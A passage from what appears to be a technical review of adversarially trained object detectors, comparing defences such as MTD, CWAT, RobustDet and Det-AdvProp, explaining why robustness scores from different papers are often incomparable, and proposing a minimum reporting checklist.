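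The fixed training images may also explain why clean accuracy falls so little. In ordinary adversarial training, each new attack targets the detector's current weaknesses. Precomputed images contain patterns that never change, so the detector can probably learn to handle them while still relying on features that a new attack could exploit. Phantom Sponges is the extreme case because it uses a single fixed pattern. A Faster R-CNN trained on it scores 78.1 on clean images and 75.0 under that pattern, but only 7.9 under OSFD.

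Winter and colleagues also varied the share of attacked training images and concluded that it is best to attack all of them. Their results for Faster R-CNN suggest that a smaller share can be worthwhile:

| Share of OSFD images in training | YOLOv3, clean | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN under OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8 | 80.4 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 74.1 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| 50% | 71.8 | 76.6 | 63.3 |
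| 75% | 72.8 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| 100% | 73.5 | 74.5 | 67.4 |

When a quarter of the training images are attacked, Faster R-CNN loses 2.6 points of clean accuracy instead of 5.9 and still gets most of the protection against these particular attacked images. YOLOv3 shows no steady trend, and its clean score is lowest when half the images are attacked. Chance differences between training runs may therefore amount to a point or two, so YOLOv3's reported loss of 2.3 points is uncertain.

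### Training on attacks to improve clean accuracy

Chen, Xie and colleagues used attacked images mainly to make detectors more accurate. Their method, Det-AdvProp, creates attacked images the same way as MTD, but the detector trains on both the clean and the attacked image. The two pass through separate batch normalisation layers because their internal features have different statistics. After training, the developer discards the layers for attacked images.

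The researchers tested six sizes of EfficientDet, a family of single-pass detectors, on COCO. Det-AdvProp alone raised clean AP by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Combining it with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image distortions, produced the headline gain of 1.1 points. Longer training does not explain the improvement, since tripling the length of ordinary training added at most 0.2 points to the two detectors the researchers checked.

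These detectors were also more accurate under noise, blur and bad weather, with gains of 0.8 to 2.7 points from Det-AdvProp alone. But Chen, Xie and colleagues did not test them against adversarial attacks, so their robustness to PGD is unknown. The training budget was usually only 1, and in use the detectors run with the normalisation layers that processed only clean images during training.

Ordinary adversarial training can lower clean AP even when the attack budget is tiny. In a comparison with Det-AdvProp at a budget of 1, Zhang and Wang's method lowered the clean AP of the second-smallest EfficientDet from 40.2 to 38.0 and that of a larger one from 46.8 to 45.3. Det-AdvProp raised them to 40.5 and 47.6. Keeping clean images in training and giving them their own normalisation layers can apparently turn a small loss into a small gain, at least when the attacks are this weak.

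The size of the detector matters too. With attacks that maximise the loss, Det-AdvProp lowered clean AP by 0.1 to 0.3 points in the three smallest models and raised it by 0.5 to 0.8 in the three largest. The small models gained only with a milder attack that steers predictions towards random labels. A larger network may have enough capacity to learn from both clean and adversarial images. Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect of size also holds at budgets of 4 or 8.

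### Feature alignment

Xu and colleagues claim that their method, feature alignment, improves both clean accuracy and robustness. They compare it with other forms of adversarial training, so the detector can still have lower clean accuracy than a standard one.

The method adds two terms to the training loss. Both average each backbone feature over the whole image, then compare the averages for an attacked image with those for the clean original. One term takes the clean features from a separate detector trained on clean images, and the other takes them from the detector being trained.

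These are the results for YOLOv3 on VOC. The robust score is advAP, their average over PGD attacks of one to ten steps.

| Steps in the training attack | Plain, clean | Plain, advAP | Aligned, clean | Aligned, advAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.4 | 20.1 | 74.5 | 21.7 |
| 2 | 66.5 | 21.7 | 71.2 | 24.1 |
| 3 | 60.4 | 20.1 | 67.7 | 24.1 |

Alignment helps more as the training attack gets stronger, raising clean AP50 by 2.1 points with a one-step attack and by 7.3 points with a three-step attack. Without alignment, going from one step to three lowers clean AP50 by 12 points and leaves advAP unchanged.

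Xu and colleagues give no standard YOLOv3 for VOC, so the drop in clean accuracy there is unknown. On COCO, alignment reduced the drop from 5.5 points of AP50 to 3.5. Other studies report drops of 20 points or more, and most of the difference probably comes from Xu and colleagues' milder training, which used a budget of only about 2.6 and put half the weight in the loss on clean images. The detector is also not very robust, with an advAP of only 12.0.

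### Constrained networks and patch defences

A detector can also gain some robustness without adversarial training. *LipSSD* limits how quickly a network's output can change with its input, and one version lost no clean accuracy on two specialised datasets. On the driving images of KITTI, it scored 80.0 on clean images and 53.8 under A_cls, while a standard SSD scored 79.8 and 22.9. On the clean runway images of LARD, it scored 95.4 and the standard SSD scored 95.1.

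The perturbations in those tests were very small. An L2 budget of 1 on a 1024 × 1024 image allows an average change of about 0.14 levels per pixel value. On VOC, the same design lowered clean AP50 from 78.7 to 65.1. KITTI has three classes and LARD has one, so those tasks may leave more room for robustness. The constraint also rules out ordinary pre-trained backbones, which may matter more on VOC because it has 20 classes.

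*KDAT* (Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) reports that its defence raised detectors' mAP by 2 to 4 points on clean images and by 10 to 15 points on attacked images. The method uses guidance from a second detector to train a detector to give the same predictions for an attacked image as for the clean original. The tests used Faster R-CNN and DETR on COCO and on INRIA, a set of photographs of people.

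The attacks here are adversarial patches. Robustness to patches does not imply robustness to small changes across the whole image, so KDAT's result does not show that a detector can withstand PGD without losing clean accuracy. Learning from a second detector can also improve accuracy by itself. Running the same training without patches would show whether the patches add to clean accuracy or reduce the gain from the second detector.

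## Comparing figures from different papers

A comparison of two defences is most reliable when the same researchers trained and attacked both. Readers often have to compare scores from different papers instead, and a difference in training or attack, or even a copying error, can look like a difference between the defences.

### One defence in three papers

MTD has three sets of scores on VOC. Zhang and Wang introduced the method in 2019. Chen et al. and Li et al. later trained their own versions. All three groups used an SSD with 300 × 300 inputs, the 07+12 training images and a budget of 8.

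| | Zhang and Wang | Chen and colleagues (fast version) | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTD, clean | 48.0 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| MTD, A_cls | 29.1 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| MTD, A_reg | 31.9 | 35.1 | 38.1 |
| Standard SSD, clean | 72.1 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| Standard SSD, A_cls | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Standard SSD, A_reg | 0.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Starting point | Random weights | A trained SSD | An SSD trained on clean VOC images |
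| Last cut in the learning rate | About pass 155 | Pass 20 | Pass 224 |
| Steps in the test attack | Not stated | 10 | 20 |
| Step size in the test attack | Not stated | Not stated | 2 |

Clean scores are measured without attacks, so the 8.7-point gap between the two later versions must come from training. The length of training is the most likely reason, because both teams started from an SSD that could already detect objects. Zhang and Wang's detector is harder to compare because they started from random weights, and their standard SSD was also 4.1 points less accurate than Li and colleagues'. The underlying SSD could therefore account for more than half of the 7.3-point gap between these two teams' MTD models.

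The close match between 48.0 and 46.6 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Chen and colleagues chose the MTD training setting that came closest to the published results. They did so because they had no official code and found no number of attack steps for the training. Zhang and Wang do print an algorithm, which takes one FGSM-type step for each of the two losses. Chen and colleagues assumed ten steps for each loss and counted 23 backward passes per weight update. The printed algorithm needs only three backward passes, plus the forward passes that compare the two attacked images. Chen and colleagues' finding that the fast version of CWAT trains 3.19 times as fast as MTD therefore applies to a much slower MTD than the published one.

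MTD's score under A_cls falls from paper to paper, as one would expect if the attacks became stronger, but its score under A_reg rises, as does the standard SSD's. Zhang and Wang may therefore have run a weaker attack on the classes than the later studies but a stronger one on the boxes. The standard SSD's scores under A_cls cannot show whether the class attack was weaker, because all three attacks reduce them almost to zero.

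Training also affects the attacked scores, so the fall from 29.1 to 19.6 does not measure the change of attack alone. Separating the two effects would require running both attacks on the same weights. Li and colleagues could do that for RobustDet because its developers had released their model, but nobody can check the 29.1 without the original MTD model.

Comparing figures from different papers can even reverse a ranking. CWAT scored 22.4 under A_cls in Chen and colleagues' tests, so it appears 6.7 points worse than MTD when compared with MTD's originally reported 29.1. When the same team trained and attacked both, CWAT scored higher, by 0.3 points in Chen and colleagues' study and by 1.4 in Li and colleagues'.

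A single paper may use one method to train several detectors, so the method's name alone does not identify a detector. Li and colleagues trained four detectors with MTD, using two designs and two kinds of backbone. Under the same attack, the detectors' AP50 ranges from 18.2 to 30.8.

### One attack in three papers

The scores for DAG, which tries to change the label of every region that might contain an object, differ even more. Three studies ran it on a standard SSD on VOC:

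| Study | What the paper says about its DAG | Standard SSD, clean | Standard SSD under DAG | Robust SSDs under DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | Budget of 8, sign of the gradient at each step | 72.1 | 0.3 | MTD 28.5 |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 steps | 77.5 | 4.9 | RobustDet 52.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Own implementation for single-pass detectors | 75.2 | 29.1 | Fast MTD 48.6, CWAT 50.3 |

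Results for a standard SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone differ widely between papers. Under the DAG attack, Zhang and Wang's model scored 0.4, while Chen and colleagues' model fell only from 80.6 to 79.5.

DAG was designed for two-stage detectors, so each team had to decide which of SSD's boxes to attack and when to stop. None of the papers fully describes these choices. The number of steps may matter most. The original DAG changes a pixel value by at most 0.5 per step, so ten steps could change it by at most 5 of the 8 permitted levels. Chen and colleagues checked their version by noting that its results resembled those in a paper on another attack, UEA, but this could not show whether their DAG was as strong as Zhang and Wang's.

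Two scores are therefore not necessarily comparable when the attacks share a name. A standard detector's score under each paper's attack code is a better guide, provided that at least one of these scores is well above zero. Here they are 0.3 and 29.1, so the two attacks differ in strength.

### Tables that mix sources

Researchers proposing a new defence usually copy the scores of older ones into their own results tables. Dong and colleagues did this in their main VOC table, where the DAG column mixes results from all three versions of the attack. In that column, CWAT scores 50.3 and MTD scores 28.5, a gap of 21.8 points. In Chen and colleagues' table, where both detectors were tested against the same version of DAG, CWAT leads the fast version of MTD by 1.7 points.

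The table's MTD row also combines results from two different detectors. The clean score and the results under A_cls, A_loc and DAG are for Zhang and Wang's detector, but the 18.2 under the class-wise attack is for Chen and colleagues' fast version. In the COCO table, all the results in the row labelled MTD are for the fast version.

Errors can also occur within a single paper. For an SSD trained with CWAT and their new recipe, Li and colleagues report an A_cls score of 27.2 in the text but 27.7 in the table. The table is probably right, because only 27.7 matches their reported gain of 6.7 points.

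Winter and colleagues' results seem to contain a larger error. Their table of localisation and classification scores lists the same values in every column for FCOS and Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. The two detectors have very different mAP scores, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. The Mask R-CNN row is probably the wrong one, because its clean AP_loc of 81.6 is below the detector's clean mAP of 86.9. For every other detector in the study, AP_loc is at least as high as mAP, as expected for a score that ignores class labels. It would be safest to check the Mask R-CNN figures with the researchers before quoting them.

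### Corrections that do not reach later papers

Papers continued to report RobustDet's published scores after Li and colleagues had reduced its AP50 under A_cls from 41.5 to 0.7. The 2024 survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues takes its scores from the defences' original papers, so they don't reflect later tests. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, from 2026, still presents RobustDet as its example of a robust architecture.

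Some papers understate the correction when they cite it. Winter and colleagues cite the retest and say that RobustDet's discriminator works mainly against strong perturbations and less well against weak ones. The retest used the same budget as the original evaluation, only with smaller steps, but a reader of their description could conclude that RobustDet is safe against strong attacks and has some trouble with mild ones.

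Such errors persist partly because a correction appears in a different paper from the original score. Li and colleagues' paper has a title about backbones, so someone looking up RobustDet may never find it. Before reusing a robust score, a reader should look for a retest in papers that cite the defence. If a retest used the same budget, the reader should use the lower of the two scores.

### Attempts at a common protocol

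Three groups have each tried to make results comparable by testing many detectors under a single protocol. The groups asked different questions, so their protocols have different gaps.

| | Li and colleagues | *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) | Winter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How robust are adversarially trained detectors? | How do existing detectors compare under attack and in bad image conditions? | Which attacks do most damage, and do they transfer? |
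| Detectors | Four designs | 61 models | Seven models |
| Adversarially trained detectors | Yes | None listed | Two designs, fine-tuned on precomputed attacks |
| Test images | VOC 2007 and COCO | COCO, with a few models on VOC | VOC 2007 |
| Attacks | PGD on three losses | FGSM, BIM and PGD | OSFD, EBAD, CAA and Phantom Sponges |
| Same budget for every attack | Yes, within each dataset | Yes | No |

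Li and colleagues' protocol comes closest to what an evaluator of adversarial training needs, because it attacks each robust detector directly with fixed settings. Li and colleagues also released their code and trained models, so a developer can run a new attack on those detectors instead of copying the reported scores.

As described in the paper, the protocol does not include random starts, restarts or repeated training runs. A new defence might also withstand attacks at the protocol's step size but fail at another, so the protocol is only a minimum test.

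**DetecBench**, the detection half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, is far broader. It uses MMDetection, a widely used collection of detectors, and reports 4,087 evaluations, which cover attacks and 25 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Its "reliability measure" for each detector is the lowest mAP under BIM and PGD. The name of the score includes the budget and the number of steps, which makes it hard to quote a result without those settings, but it omits the step size.

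DetecBench contains little about adversarial training. It discusses adversarially trained segmentation models but lists no adversarially trained detectors, and it leaves support for adversarial training to future work. Its main finding about attacks is that a detector's accuracy on clean images does not predict its robustness to attack.

The developers defend their use of generic attacks by saying that they care about the models' relative performance, not their absolute scores. This argument works only if a stronger attack would leave the ranking unchanged, and their own segmentation tests include a counterexample. Mask2Former looked slightly more robust than the other models under 20 steps of PGD. When the developers attacked it again with 40 steps and a smaller budget of 2, its mean IoU fell to 0.35, compared with 3.8 for SegFormer. They concluded that Mask2Former was "merely harder to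 attack".

They also analyse the detectors by mAP alone, because it correlates closely with AP on small, medium and large objects. But they show this correlation for clean, foggy and dark images, not for attacked ones. They also don't show it for the AP values at different overlap thresholds, which can differ widely from each other under A_reg.

Winter and colleagues focus more on comparing attacks than defences, using COCO-trained detectors on VOC images. They leave out printed attacks, which are hard to reproduce, and patches, whose visibility has to be measured differently. They also leave out attacks meant only to hide objects, because no recent one had public code.

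Two detectors with the same name can behave differently, an easily overlooked source of confusion that their benchmark removes. They tested the TOG attack on two implementations of YOLOv3. On the implementation TOG was developed for, mAP fell from 78.7 to 1.9. On MMDetection's version, the same perturbations lowered mAP only from 75.8 to 59.5.

The next table shows some of their transfer results, as the percentage of clean mAP each detector lost. OSFD appears three times because they computed it on three detectors. Swin is a family of transformer backbones.

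| Detector under test | Backbone | Clean mAP | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | CAA 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 90.7% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 95.7% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 54.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% | 15.8% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% | 10.6% |
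| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% | 3.8% |

Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors. Their data support this for DINO but not for DETR, another transformer detector, which lost about nine tenths of its mAP under OSFD. DINO did worst when the attack was generated on Mask R-CNN, the only source model with a related backbone. They did not attack DINO directly, so its high scores show that these attacks failed to transfer, not that it is robust.

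The benchmark does not include MTD, CWAT, RobustDet or Li and colleagues' detectors.

### No public ranking of robust detectors

Image classification has the RobustBench leaderboard, where a developer can look up a rival's current score instead of copying it from an old paper. Adversarially trained detectors appear to have no equivalent as of late 2026. Winter and colleagues write that detection lacks any standardised evaluation.

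Some parts of a ranking already exist. Li and colleagues' released detectors could be the first entries, and DetecBench could serve as a model for storing the results. Its segmentation tool can return a stored score instead of repeating an evaluation. A ranking would also need an attack that researchers accept as strong enough and a way to lower a score when someone finds a better attack. Without a way to lower scores, RobustDet would have stayed near the top.

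### A minimum report

Until there is such a ranking, each paper has to give enough detail for others to judge its figures. The table lists the minimum an evaluation should state. Its entries describe the Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues trained on VOC with their own recipe.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Detector** | |
| Design and backbone | Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid, ResNet-50 |
| Input size | 1000 × 600 |
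| Starting weights | Backbone adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet |
| Training images | VOC 07+12, 16,551 images |
| Training attack | Total loss, budget 8, free training with m = 4 |
| Training length | 24 epochs, counting each replay of a batch |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.0001, one tenth of that for the backbone |
| **Test** | |
| Test images | All 4,952 of VOC 2007 |
| Metric | AP50; 11-point or all-point rule not stated |
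| Norm and budget | L-infinity, 8 on the 0–255 scale |
| Budget applied before or after resizing | Not stated |
| Losses attacked | A_cls, A_reg and A_cwa, each on the defended detector |
| Steps and step size | 20 steps of 2 |
| Random start and restarts | Not stated |
| Check on step size | Four sizes tried, scores not listed |
| Check on number of steps | None reported |
| **Scores** | |
| Standard detector, clean | 80.4 |
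| Standard detector under attack | A_cls 0.1, A_reg 0.2, A_cwa 0.0 |
| Robust detector, clean | 69.7 |
| Clean cost | 10.7 points (13%) |
| Robust detector under attack | A_cls 32.2, A_reg 51.8, A_cwa 34.4 |
| Lowest robust score | 32.2 |
| AP75 or COCO AP | Not reported on VOC |
| Number of training runs | Not stated |
| **Release** | Code and trained models are public |

Even one of the most careful papers in the field omits several details needed for comparison. Readers may be able to find some of them, such as the AP rule and the random start, in the released code. The number of training runs is harder to find, and it matters whenever two methods differ by only a point or two.

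### Deciding whether two figures may be compared

If both models are public, the best course is to run the same attack on each. Otherwise, a reader can work through these checks:

1. **Trace each figure to the paper that measured it.** Check that the number and the version of the method match the original.
2. **Look for a retest.** If someone has found a lower score for the same model at the same budget, use that one.
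3. **Compare the test images and the metric.** If the dataset or the overlap threshold differs, the figures are not comparable.
4. **For clean accuracy, compare the standard detectors.** If their scores differ, compare each defence's loss from its own baseline.
5. **For robustness, compare the attacks.** The norm, budget, loss, number of steps and step size should match, and both attacks should target the tested detector itself.
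6. **If the attacks differ, work out which is stronger.** A detector that scores higher under the stronger attack is probably the more robust one. If the higher score comes from the weaker attack, the figures do not show which detector is better.
7. **Treat a gap of one or two points as a tie** unless both papers report repeated training runs.

The sixth check makes some comparisons possible. Plain adversarial training gave an SSD a score of 18.3 under A_cls in Zhang and Wang's study and 20.7 in Li and colleagues'. If Li and colleagues' attack was stronger, as seems likely, their detector is probably at least as robust. The original MTD scored 29.1, but under Zhang and Wang's attack, which was probably weaker, so this does not show that MTD is better than Li and colleagues' detector.

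Two versions of Faster R-CNN are harder to compare. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned one on OSFD images, and it scores 74.5 on clean images and 67.4 under OSFD. Li and colleagues' detector scores 69.7 and 32.2. Both papers use the VOC 2007 test images and an overlap threshold of 0.5, and both report a standard detector that scores 80.4, so the pair passes the first four checks. The equal baselines are partly a coincidence, since Winter and colleagues' detectors were also trained on COCO, but the losses in clean accuracy, 5.9 and 10.7 points, can at least be roughly compared.

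The robust scores fail the fifth check, because Winter and colleagues probably did not attack the defended detector itself. Comparing 67.4 with 32.2 therefore doesn't show which detector is more robust. Running A_cls on both detectors would show this.
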